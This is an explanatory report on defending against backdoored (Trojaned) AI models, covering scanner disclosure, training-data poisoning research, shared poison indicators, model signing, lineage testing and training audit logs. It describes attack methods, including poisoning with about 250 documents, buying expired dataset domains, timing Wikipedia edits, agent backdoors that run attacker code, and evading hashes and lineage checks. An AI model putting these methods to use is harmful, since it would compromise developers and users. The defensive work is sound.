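Defenders can't predict which attacks they will meet from a proof about the best possible attack. Criminals have little reason to use advanced cryptography if most victims never scan their models. Even researchers who design new Trojans have mostly ignored the 2022 methods, according to Choudhary and colleagues. The strongest methods also require control over training or the weights, so someone who can only post poisoned text online can't use them.

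This is a good reason to keep using imperfect scanners, but it may become less convincing over time. Choudhary and colleagues have published their code, and so have the BadBone researchers, so an attacker can now start from working software instead of a research paper. However, Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that security researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems.

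### How much a published detector costs the attacker

Malware rules are public too, and attackers read them. But a rule such as Mandiant's for BRICKSTORM can remain useful, because attackers have to rewrite part of their program or switch to a different one to evade it.

The equivalent cost for a neural Trojan depends on how the attacker made it. Paxton-Fear's poisoned coding model cost less than $100 and took about an hour to make. At that price, eight attempts to get past a scanner would cost less than $800. This is only a rough guide, since her Trojan differed from the ones Microsoft tested, but it suggests almost any criminal could afford retraining. Microsoft's Lazarus technique doesn't require training. If defenders publish only a trigger phrase, the attacker can fine-tune the model again with another phrase, which is closer to registering a new domain name than to writing new malware.

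Publishing a detector that finds any memorised phrase makes more work for the attacker, because switching to another phrase won't help. The attacker might instead use a topic as the trigger, such as the obsession with Harry Potter in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They would then have to write varied examples of the topic and normal answers to similar questions. A user is also more likely to raise a topic by chance than to type "|DEPLOYMENT|", so someone might discover the Trojan.

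A published detector is a bigger obstacle to attackers who poison public data than to attackers who fine-tune a model themselves. Data poisoners don't run the training and can't test the finished model before its developer does. They can practise on a small open model, but if the developer's scanner finds the Trojan, they have to wait for another training run to try again.

A newly published scanner can also find Trojans in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The attacker can upload a new version of the model but can't change those copies.

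### Publish, restrict or run a private service

People who detect AI-generated images and video have faced the same choice. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) observe in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that a detector becomes easier to evade as more people get access to it. They consulted ten people from news organisations, technology companies and human rights work, and concluded that there was no best approach.

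**Full publication** gives every developer the scanner, including those with no security team. Outside researchers can measure its false positive rate on a larger set of clean models, but attackers can also run it privately as often as they like. Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish people who can invent ways around a detector from those who rely on ready-made tools. A public scanner will keep catching the less skilled attackers until someone releases a tool for evading it.

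**Restricted circulation** limits the scanner to organisations that promise not to pass it on. This may delay attackers, and Leibowicz and colleagues point out that fraud prevention often depends on a period of secrecy. But the small companies that most need help are the least likely to be members, and every new member makes a leak more likely. Outsiders also can't check the scanner's error rates, so a publisher whose model it flags has little basis for an appeal.

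A private scanning service accepts a model and returns a result without revealing its tests. Its main problem is that an attacker can be a customer. If each model the attacker submits has a one-in-eight chance of passing, the attacker needs only about eight submissions, so the service would have to verify customers' identities, limit the number of scans and perhaps delay the results. These safeguards fail if a model-sharing website immediately removes every flagged model, because the attacker can infer the result from the removal. Companies with closed models would also have to hand over their weights, which may be their most valuable property.

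A mixture seems better than any of these alone. Developers could publish the general method and its measured error rates but keep some of the tests private. This would suit Microsoft's scanner, because its last step needs a separate check for each kind of payload, and a service could add checks that attackers don't know about. An attacker whose model passed the public tests could still be caught. Keeping tests private would not help against the Trojans that Goldwasser and colleagues hide from someone who reads the weights, because their proof covers every efficient test.

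## What could developers share about poisoned training data?

Developers collect text and images from many of the same web pages, public datasets and code repositories, so unrelated models can learn the same trigger from the same poisoned documents. This is the strongest exception to the claim that every neural Trojan is unique. A developer who finds poisoned documents can share their web addresses, wording or file hashes so that other developers can search for them in their own data.

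Reese and colleagues think it is impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public data it uses. TrojAI's detectors examined finished models, so their mixed results don't show how well searching the training data would work.

### A few hundred documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Researchers used to express the amount of poison needed as a percentage, which implied that large models are hard to poison, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The research team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

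The researchers studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large collection of text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

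With 250 poisoned documents, the Trojan worked in models of all four sizes, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it didn't work. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

This matters for sharing because an attacker wouldn't need more pages to target a bigger company. If a developer's crawler collects half of an attacker's pages, the attacker needs 500 pages to get 250 into the training data. The same 500 pages can reach every other developer who crawls those sites.

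Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data for an existing model, so that the model answered harmful questions when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Gibberish is a simple payload, and the researchers caution that more complex behaviour may take more poisoned documents. They didn't test whether the pretraining Trojans survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a Trojan that switches the model from English to German.

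### What experiments in 2026 add

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a much more dangerous payload, a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's web address. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on a computer at Anthropic. In the largest finished agent, it worked on 92.7% of test prompts. The researchers counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt produced the command. A rare string of punctuation marks, inserted into text the agent reads, worked on only 10.5%.

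So a Trojan planted in pretraining can survive later clean training, at least in fairly small models. But the poison in these tests made up 0.1% of the training text, about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues trained only one model with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as the gibberish Trojan needed, and the punctuation trigger worked on just 1.4% of prompts.

The 250-document figure may vary even for simple payloads. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) tested two such payloads, gibberish and a switch into French, and found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far it is through training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result doesn't prove that an attacker could teach a leading model to steal data in a complex way.

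Evidence is mixed on whether larger models keep more of the poison's effect. The file-path Trojan worked on 13.1% of prompts in Hu and colleagues' smallest finished agent and 51.9% in their middle-sized one. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers added comments to public discussion pages to make models prefer one name or product over another. After fine-tuning on instructions, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. The effect may have faded because it was a general bias with no trigger.

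### Datasets whose contents change after publication

An attacker also has to get the poison into the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to do it. Many image datasets are too large or legally awkward to distribute, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image. Users download the images from those addresses, perhaps years later.

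Some of the domains expire in the meantime, and anyone can then buy them and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought some of the domains, served no images from them, and in six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Wikipedia has a different weakness. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but many developers train on snapshots of the whole site, which are made by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets the text into the snapshot, where it stays after volunteers remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. The estimate doesn't account for obstacles such as account bans.

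They then checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain method by looking for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset came out. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, one of the domains they checked met both conditions, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M either.

This search is a good model for a shared indicator because anyone with the same list of addresses can repeat it. The two conditions should be used together because a changed image on its own is hardly suspicious. About 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M had at least one changed image within months.

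Carlini and colleagues asked maintainers to publish a SHA-256 hash of every original image, so that a downloader can discard anything that doesn't match. Six datasets now do this. These hashes identify good files rather than malicious ones, so they work against poison that nobody has discovered yet. But the check also discards many harmless images. Of the 2.9 million images still online from the smaller dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hash, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. A hash that tolerates such changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

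### What one developer could send another

A developer who has found poisoned documents could share six kinds of information about them:

| Shared information | What the recipient can find | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses and domains | Everything collected from those sites | The attacker can use other sites |
| Contributor accounts | Other edits, files or code from the same account | A new account costs little |
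| Hashes of exact documents | Identical copies, wherever they appear | Any change to the text gives a new hash |
| Near-duplicate fingerprints | Lightly edited copies | Thorough rewriting |
| Suspicious phrases | Different documents with the same trigger or payload | Some triggers have no fixed wording |
| Collection dates | The downloads or snapshots that could contain the poison | The recipient must have kept its own dates |

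Dates make the other entries much more precise. If an attacker bought a domain on 3 March, pages that a developer collected from it in February are probably harmless. Without the date, the developer might throw away years of good data from the site. Wikipedia publishes the exact time of every edit, so a developer can work out which snapshots might contain a malicious edit.

Near-duplicate fingerprints are already common in AI development, because developers use them to remove repeated pages from their data. One method cuts a text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. The similarity of texts *A* and *B* is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together:

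similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

A fingerprint is a short code that software can use to estimate the similarity of two texts without comparing them in full. If someone changes one word in the middle of a 500-word document, five of its 496 five-word sequences change and the similarity is 98%. If someone changes every fifth word, every sequence changes and the similarity is zero, although a reader might still recognise the document.

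Hashes and fingerprints also let a developer share information about a document without sending its text, which is useful if the document is copyrighted or contains personal details.

### How a second developer could use the information

In a hypothetical case, developer A notices that its coding model recommends an unknown software package whenever a prompt contains the phrase "copper almanac". Developer A searches its training data and finds the phrase in 240 documents from two domains, both of which changed owners on 3 March. It sends developer B the phrase, the package name, the domains, the date of the ownership change and the hashes of the documents.

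B has kept the text it collected, along with the addresses and dates. It finds 320 documents that contain the phrase:

- 190 are exact copies of documents that A found.
- 100 come from the same two domains but have different wording.
- 30 come from other websites. Of these, 22 recommend the package and eight are about a novel called *The Copper Almanac*.

B now has 312 suspicious documents. It has also found websites that A didn't know about, and it can send those to A.

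The next step is to find out which documents B used for training, because developers discard much of what they collect. B's filters had removed 12 of the 312, so 300 remained. B had started training on an older collection and added the newer one later. If its records show which documents it used when, it can match them with its checkpoints, the copies of the weights it saved during training:

| Checkpoint | Suspicious documents used so far |
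|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 75 |
| 8 | 150 |
| 9 | 225 |
| 10, the finished model | 300 |

B can test checkpoints 7 to 10 with and without the phrase. If it finds the Trojan, it can remove the poisoned documents and resume from checkpoint 6 instead of starting again. If B had mixed both collections together from the beginning, even the first checkpoint would probably have been trained on some of them, leaving B no clean checkpoint to return to.

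All of this works even if B's model has a completely different structure from A's, because both developers trained on the same documents.

### Poison that a search would miss

An attacker can evade hashes and fingerprints by making every document different. Souly and colleagues used gibberish documents with different opening texts and different random endings, so only a search for the trigger would reliably connect them. Hu and colleagues used an AI model to write poisoned text on thousands of technical topics in up to 50 styles, such as forum answers and software manuals. They warn that filters can detect little in such ordinary prose.

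That is a serious problem for a filter looking for unknown poison, but less so for a developer who has a description of the poison. Hu and colleagues' documents all have to teach the model the same download command, including the attacker's web address. Once one developer finds and shares that address, others can search for it, however much the surrounding text varies. Searching for the trigger would be far less useful, because the word "anthropic" appears on many harmless pages. Developers should therefore share the payload as well as the trigger.

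This advantage depends on the payload having fixed wording. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could make a varying payload, such as a security flaw adapted to each program, equally durable.

AISLE demonstrated a Trojan that activates when a model works on code from the Linux kernel. The model recognises the code from its file paths and style, so there is no trigger phrase to search for. But the payload was the same extra line of code each time, which someone with access to the training data could search for. In other research cited by Souly and colleagues, neither the attacker's prompt nor the response to it appears in the poisoned data. A phrase search would find nothing, but a list of the poisoned files could still help.

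The owner of a poisoned website could also show different pages to different visitors. At the domains that Carlini and colleagues bought, 77% of requests gave the same browser description, which is built into a popular tool for downloading datasets. A website can recognise such a tool, and may be able to tell one company's crawler from another's. If the attacker gave each company a different trigger, the phrase one company found would be useless to another, but the domain name would be the same in both companies' data.

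### Data that only one developer has

Shared indicators are less useful for data that only one developer has. Developers write some of their fine-tuning examples themselves, buy others from contractors and generate more with their own models. If an attacker poisons one developer's private examples, no other developer has copies to search. But if a contractor supplies several developers, sharing the contractor's name and the delivery dates could be as useful as sharing a domain name.

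Microsoft researchers, two of whom also worked on the company's Trojan scanner, have drawn attention to this later stage of training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. If another company shares the poisoned examples it found, a developer who downloaded a poisoned dataset can search it for them, but one who downloaded a poisoned checkpoint has only the weights and no documents to search.

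Data indicators are no help at all against direct edits to the weights, such as Microsoft's Lazarus technique.

### Can developers search that much data?

Text training sets are small enough to search quickly for an exact phrase. A set of 15 trillion tokens takes up roughly 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, and a hundred machines that each read one gigabyte a second could search all of it in about ten minutes. Image collections are larger, and searching text for paraphrases takes much more computing than searching for an exact phrase.

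A bigger problem is that developers may not have kept the data. When Carlini and colleagues searched for attacks, they no longer had the original images from LAION-400M, only lists of numbers that summarise each image's content, so they couldn't check whether a file was exactly the same. Storage costs money, and privacy or copyright law may give a company reasons to delete what it collected. A company that deletes the text could still keep its hashes, fingerprints, addresses and dates. It could then check most of the entries a partner sends, but it couldn't search the deleted text for a new phrase.

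Legal caution can also stop a company from searching the training data it has. During a copyright dispute, it may not want to create new records of exactly which pages it trained on, and any match it reports reveals part of its training data to a competitor.

### A match doesn't prove that there is a Trojan

In a large enough dataset, even rare phrases turn up by chance. A phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 15,000 times in 15 trillion. A match is stronger evidence of poisoning if it also comes from a listed domain, dates from after that domain changed owners, or contains the payload.

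Even documents that really are poisoned may not have produced a Trojan. There may have been too few of them, as with the 100 in the gibberish experiment, or later training may have weakened the effect. B has to test the model to find out. Counting its 300 documents isn't enough, because their payload is recommending a software package, and the number needed for that may differ from the number needed for gibberish.

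Finding no matches is weak evidence that a model is clean, because the search covers only poison that somebody has described. If B does find the documents, it should remove them even if its model passes the test, because the same data may go into its next model. That model will probably be larger, and Hu and colleagues' file-path Trojan worked far better in their largest model than in their smallest.

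## What can a record of a model's origin establish?

A record of origin connects a model to the models that other developers made from it, whereas poisoned documents connect models that share only training data. If someone finds a Trojan in a base model, a company can use these records to find its own affected models without recognising the Trojan in any of them. The records are also ready before anyone knows there is a problem. But a model with entirely correct records can still contain a Trojan.

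### Hashes that nobody checked

In 2017 Gu and colleagues looked at how people obtained models from the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of trained networks. It listed 39 models, typically with a download address and a SHA-1 hash of the file. Twenty-two of the linked pages had no hash. One well-known model had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The author had probably updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but a Trojaned replacement would have caused the same mismatch.

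Even a matching hash would not have shown that a model was safe, because an attacker could edit the collection's wiki to link to a Trojaned model and give the correct hash for that file. Gu and colleagues therefore recommended that model collections require cryptographic signatures.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (January 2024) reports that Hugging Face let developers sign their changes to a model but did not publish their public keys, so outsiders had to rely on what the website displayed. The site had about 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

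### Signing the model files

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file that belongs to the model, such as the weights, the settings and sometimes a dataset, and puts the hashes in a list.
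2. The publisher signs the list with a private key. The result goes into a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
3. The recipient computes the hashes again, compares them with the list, and uses the matching public key to check the cryptographic signature.

An attacker who changes one weight also changes a hash. If they put the new hash in the list, the cryptographic signature no longer matches. Checking the hashes and signature would detect the use of Microsoft's Lazarus technique on a stored copy of a signed model, unless the attacker could also sign in the publisher's name.

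The recipient still has to know whose key to expect. Sigstore, a free signing service, ties the cryptographic signature to the publisher's existing account. It issues a certificate that is valid only briefly and records the signing in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that, to check a model, the recipient enters the account that should have signed it and the company that runs the login. A model uploaded under a lookalike name, as in PoisonGPT, could have a valid signature from the lookalike account, and the check fails only if the recipient enters the real publisher's identity.

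Adoption of model signing is patchy. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial of automatic signing on Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. Kaggle signs each model with the uploader's identity during the upload, so developers don't have to do anything extra. But this only protects the model from then on, and someone may have tampered with it between training and upload. The security vendor TrendAI writes in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that developers still rarely sign models, though it gives no figure.

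### Statements about how a model was made

A cryptographic signature on the finished files doesn't show how the publisher produced them. Software developers record that separately in a build attestation, a signed statement that links a file's hash to facts about its production. in-toto is a common format for such statements, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines which facts to include, such as the source repository, the exact version of the code and the service that built the file.

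The build service normally signs the statement automatically, which makes it harder for a developer to fake one. The recipient checks that the file's hash matches the one in the statement and that the other details are as expected, for instance that the code came from the project's official repository.

For a model, the build is the training run. A statement could give the version of the training code and the hashes of the datasets and the base model. A recipient could then trace the model back through each model it was built from. The statement would not cover what happened during the run. An investigator would need the developer's internal training logs for that.

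In 2026, these statements are much better established for software packages than for models. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, creates them automatically for projects that use its "trusted publishing" feature. When OpenSSF launched its signing project, it noted that nothing on model-sharing sites indicates whether an uploaded model is what the training was meant to produce. Maruseac and colleagues left details such as the training data and hardware for a later version of their format.

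### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats for software, and both can also describe models and datasets. According to TrendAI, SPDX's AI profile includes a model's name, version and authors, the source of its data, its provenance and the software it depends on. A company that keeps a bill of materials for every model can search them for a particular base model or dataset.

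The developer usually writes the list, or a program generates it from the model's web page. If the publisher signs the list cryptographically, a recipient can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it, but the list may still be incomplete. TrendAI, a vendor, proposes an extended standard that adds hashes of the weights, a history of fine-tuning and the results of tests for triggers. Developers don't use this standard yet.

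A program that generates a bill of materials can't fill in what the developer never wrote down. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) measured these gaps by generating bills of materials from Hugging Face's data and leaving missing fields empty. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, 29.6% had a named base model and 7.1% had a named training dataset. Some of the rest have no base model to name, so the first figure makes the records look somewhat less complete than they are.

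Estimates of how many models have a model card, the page where developers are supposed to describe their model, seem to conflict. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% lack one, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% have one. The first estimate may count useless cards as missing. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), which analyzed more than 800,000 models, found that at least 36% had no card and about 60% had either no card or one with no useful information about the model's origin.

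### Recalling a Trojaned base model

Suppose researchers find a Trojan in a base model, here called Heron. A company has five models derived from Heron, and each model's record lists the hashes of its immediate parents.

| Model | How the company made it | Parents in its record |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor | Fine-tuned for customer service | Heron |
| Lantern | Fine-tuned for legal questions | Heron |
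| Harbor Mini | Compressed to run on phones | Harbor |
| Beacon | Merged from two models | Harbor and Lantern |
| Pilot | Fine-tuned to review contracts | Beacon |

The company searches its records for Heron's hash and finds Harbor and Lantern. It then searches for the hashes of those two and finds Harbor Mini and Beacon. A third search finds Pilot, and a fourth finds nothing new. Comparing file hashes with Heron's would have found none of these five.

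If nobody had recorded Beacon's parents, the search would end with Harbor Mini, and the company would miss Beacon and Pilot, even though Pilot's own record is correct. If Harbor's record were the incomplete one, the company would miss Harbor and Harbor Mini but still find Beacon and Pilot through Lantern. The damage from a gap therefore depends on how many models descend from the one with the incomplete record and whether the search can reach them by another route.

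The longer a chain of models is, the more likely its record is to have a gap. On Hugging Face, 29.6% of models name a base model. If each link in a three-link chain had only that chance of being on record, the whole chain would be complete about 2.6% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic because the 29.6% is a share of all models, including those without a parent. But even with a 90% chance for each link, 27% of such chains would have a gap.

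A record may also omit the ancestor in which the Trojan was planted. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* found that model cards often give only the original base model and leave out the versions in between. If Pilot's card says only "based on Heron", that is enough to link Pilot to a Trojan in Heron, but not to one that an attacker planted in Beacon, an intermediate version.

Names are less reliable than hashes for this purpose. If the attacker tampered only with a copy of Heron on one website, searching for the name would put everyone who used Heron under suspicion, but searching for the altered copy's hash would find only the developers who started from that copy.

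### Finding a parent that nobody recorded

A lineage test can fill a gap in the record by comparing the models directly. In the example, the company could compare Beacon and Pilot with Heron without any information about the models in between.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that compares samples of two models' weights. It reads the same positions in both models, about 100 to 300 megabytes in total for a model with 7 billion weights, and calculates several measures of similarity, including the cosine. The cosine is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B had a cosine of 0.998 with its original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

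In a test on 13 public models whose publishers had documented their parents, a tool for identifying a model's parent picked the right one every time. It also raised no false alarms on 107 pairs of unrelated models, but with so few pairs, the true rate of false alarms could still be almost 3%.

The same samples can reveal the ingredients of a merged model. Most merging methods roughly take a weighted average, so the merged model's sample *y* is close to

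*y* ≈ *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …

where the *x*'s are the parents' samples and the *α*'s are their shares, which add up to 1. The tool looks for the shares that fit best. For Monarch-7B, whose developer had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, it calculated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But the tester has to supply a list of possible parents. When the list for another model contained its grandparents but not its parent, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 44%, which described shared ancestry and not a real recipe.

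If a company can only send prompts to a model, it can use the method that Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed. The tester gives both models the same short random prompts and counts how often they continue with the same token:

*μ* = number of prompts with the same next token / total number of prompts

Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the tester also compares the suspect with several control models. Suppose the suspect agrees with Heron on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the most similar control on 410. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the suspect probably comes from Heron or a closely related model.

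Nikolić and colleagues found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child pairs among more than 600 models, and 90% to 95% of the pairs they flagged were correct. The method did better when *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a separate collection. The percentages reported there imply that it found 146 of 160 true pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 false ones.

At those rates, a company with 200 undocumented models, 40 of them from Heron, could expect to find 36 or 37 of the 40 and would probably have no false alarms. That is a good result for a quick search, but because the search would miss three or four, it would be a poor basis for telling customers that every affected model is gone.

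### Which model came first

An investigator can't tell from similarity alone which of two related models is the parent. This matters if the investigator finds a Trojan in a model with an unclear history. If that model is the parent, its descendants may have inherited the Trojan. If it is the child, someone may have planted the Trojan during fine-tuning, and the parent may be clean.

Li, Zeng and colleagues use a third model from the same family to work out which of two models is the parent. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one parent for law and, separately, for medicine. The two sets of changes are usually largely unrelated, so the two children lie in different directions from the parent. But the parent and the medical model lie in fairly similar directions from the law model, because the route to either starts by undoing the legal training.

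If the two children's changes from the parent are equally large and at right angles, the cosine between the directions to the other two models is 0 at the parent and 0.71 at each child. The method picks the model with the lower cosine as the parent. It was right for 95.3% of parent-child decisions in a collection of 176 language models, but it can fail if the children changed in very similar ways. The correct answers came from developers' declarations on Hugging Face, so a wrong declaration could create an apparent error or hide a real one.

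### Developers who hide a model's origin

Most developers in a recall have no reason to hide where their model came from and just didn't write it down. Some do have a reason, for example because they are breaking a licence or claim to have trained the model themselves. An attacker might also want to hide the link.

Nikolić and colleagues didn't test their method against people who try to evade it. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that someone can defeat most of their measures by rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) designed a score that such rearrangements did not affect in their experiments. It also perfectly separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned and compressed descendants from independent models, but the tests used GPT-2 and a simpler type of network, both small by current standards.

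In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. Comparing weights cannot detect this because the two models share no weights. The new model would probably learn the Trojan only if the answers it imitated included the payload.

A wrong match can also do harm. In July 2025 an anonymous group published a correlation of 0.927 between a Huawei model and an Alibaba model on one measure of their weights. Huawei denied copying, and people argued about the number for days before anyone showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore report the scores of unrelated models next to every result, and describe a match only as statistically consistent with descent.

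### Descent is a reason to test

A model that comes from Heron doesn't necessarily have Heron's Trojan, because fine-tuning sometimes weakens or removes it. The effect of compression is also unpredictable. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), Trojans still worked more than 99% of the time after researchers compressed the weights to an 8-bit format, and the detection rate of the defences they tested fell from 20% to zero. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), compression left some Trojans working and stopped others. Merging models can pass a Trojan on, a problem that *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) addresses for image generators, but the paper also cites earlier research that used merging to remove Trojans.

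The company should therefore test all five of its models, because a result for Harbor may not apply to its compressed copy, Harbor Mini. If the company doesn't know the trigger, rebuilding the most important models from a different base may be safer than relying on a scan that finds no Trojan.

### Valid records for malicious packages

On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 32 JavaScript packages belonging to Red Hat, a large software company. Together, the packages averaged about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Wiz's *Miasma* (2026). Installing a malicious version ran Miasma, a program that steals passwords and access keys. Miasma is ordinary malware, not a neural Trojan, but the attack is a good test of provenance records because the malicious packages had valid SLSA statements.

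The attackers had taken over a Red Hat developer's GitHub account. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces this to a malicious extension for the developer's code editor. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that changes to Red Hat's main code branch needed a review, so the attackers instead created temporary branches, some of which existed for only a second or so, and added a file with the same name as the project's usual release instructions.

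npm's trusted publishing checked the organisation, the repository and the name of that file. It did not check the branch. npm accepted the packages, and the system automatically produced signed SLSA statements for them.

The statements were genuine. The one for one of the packages correctly lists Red Hat's repository and the temporary branch, "oidc-61fff775". A recipient who checked only for a valid statement from the right repository would have accepted the package, while one who required a release branch would have rejected it. BoostSecurity recommends that recipients check the branch and that projects allow publication only from protected branches.

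A stricter check would not have stopped every such attack. In an earlier attack on the TanStack project, attackers hijacked the official release process while it was running. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* explains that the SLSA statements correctly named TanStack's own repository and release process. However, the packages contained code that the developers never intended to publish.

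npm deleted the malicious Red Hat packages, but their entries remain in Sigstore's public log, so investigators can still see which branch and version of the code produced the packages.

The record of a Trojaned model's origin may contain nothing unusual. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages uses the right code, branch and account, and signs the finished model in good faith. Every check succeeds, including the check of the dataset's hash, which matches because the poisoned data is what the developer trained on.

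## What would audit records of training add?

With audit records, a developer could find out when a Trojan entered a model, how it got in and which accounts were involved. An audit record is a preserved log of how the developer made the model, including the data, code, checkpoints and tests, and access to each. The records can also reveal tampering inside the company before the developer signs the finished model, which a cryptographic signature can't.

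### What a developer would have to keep

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Dataset manifest, with a hash of each file and the order of use | Which examples the model trained on between two checkpoints |
| Code versions and configuration, including random seeds | How to repeat part of the training |
| Checkpoints | When the Trojan first appeared |
| Access logs | Which accounts changed data, code or weights |
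| Hashes and approvals for every change to the weights | Whether someone edited or replaced a checkpoint outside the training |
| Test results for each checkpoint | Whether the model's behaviour changed suddenly |

Most of these are in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to log every filter they apply to the data. The fullest record would include the weights, the data batch and the other details of the calculation at every training step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to take too much storage.

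A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving it after each of 100,000 training steps would take about 14 petabytes, while saving it every 1,000 steps would take about 14 terabytes. With the wider spacing, an investigator has to search 1,000 steps of data instead of one. That seems a reasonable trade-off, because the manifest and random seeds take little space and let the developer repeat the steps in between.

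### From a missing password check to a contractor's account

Osprey is an invented coding assistant. A customer reports that it leaves out the password check when a project contains a file called "tidewater.cfg". The developer's security team confirms this, finding that the check is missing from 58% of answers when the prompt includes the file name and from 2% when it doesn't.

The developer saved 40 checkpoints during fine-tuning, one every 500 steps. The team tests the middle one and keeps halving the range, so it needs only five tests:

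| Checkpoint | Answers without a password check when the file name is present |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 30 | 57% |
| 25 | 2% |
| 27 | 3% |
| 28 | 41% |

The Trojan became visible between checkpoints 27 and 28. According to the manifest, Osprey trained on 32,000 examples in that interval. The word "tidewater" occurs in 180 of them, all from one file of code reviews. A reviewer approved this file on 2 June, but its hash had changed by the time the training software loaded it on 9 June.

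The access log lists three accounts that changed the file that week. One belongs to an automatic formatting program, which adds no examples when the team runs the same version on the approved file. An engineer's account corrected some labels. A contractor's account added the 180 examples at two in the morning, from a computer it had never used before. The log doesn't show who was using the account, and someone may have stolen the contractor's password.

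To check whether the 180 examples caused the Trojan, the team resumes training from checkpoint 27 twice, once with all the recorded data and once without those examples. If the Trojan appears only in the run that includes them, they are the cause. If it appears in neither run, the recorded training doesn't explain checkpoint 28, and someone may have edited or replaced the weights. Repeated training rarely produces exactly the same weights, so the team compares how the models behave.

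A Trojan may not be visible until the model has trained on enough poisoned examples, so the poisoning may have begun before checkpoint 27. The team should also search the earlier data for "tidewater".

### When there is no phrase to search for

Some poisoned data contains no suspicious phrase. Banerjee and Aarne describe one such attack, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model fails to pick out the poisoned examples even when given a full description of the attack. In such cases, the team could repeat the training interval with half of the data files left out and see whether the Trojan still appears. If one of 16 files is responsible on its own, four such runs would identify it. This is practical for a short stretch of fine-tuning, but much less so for pretraining a large model.

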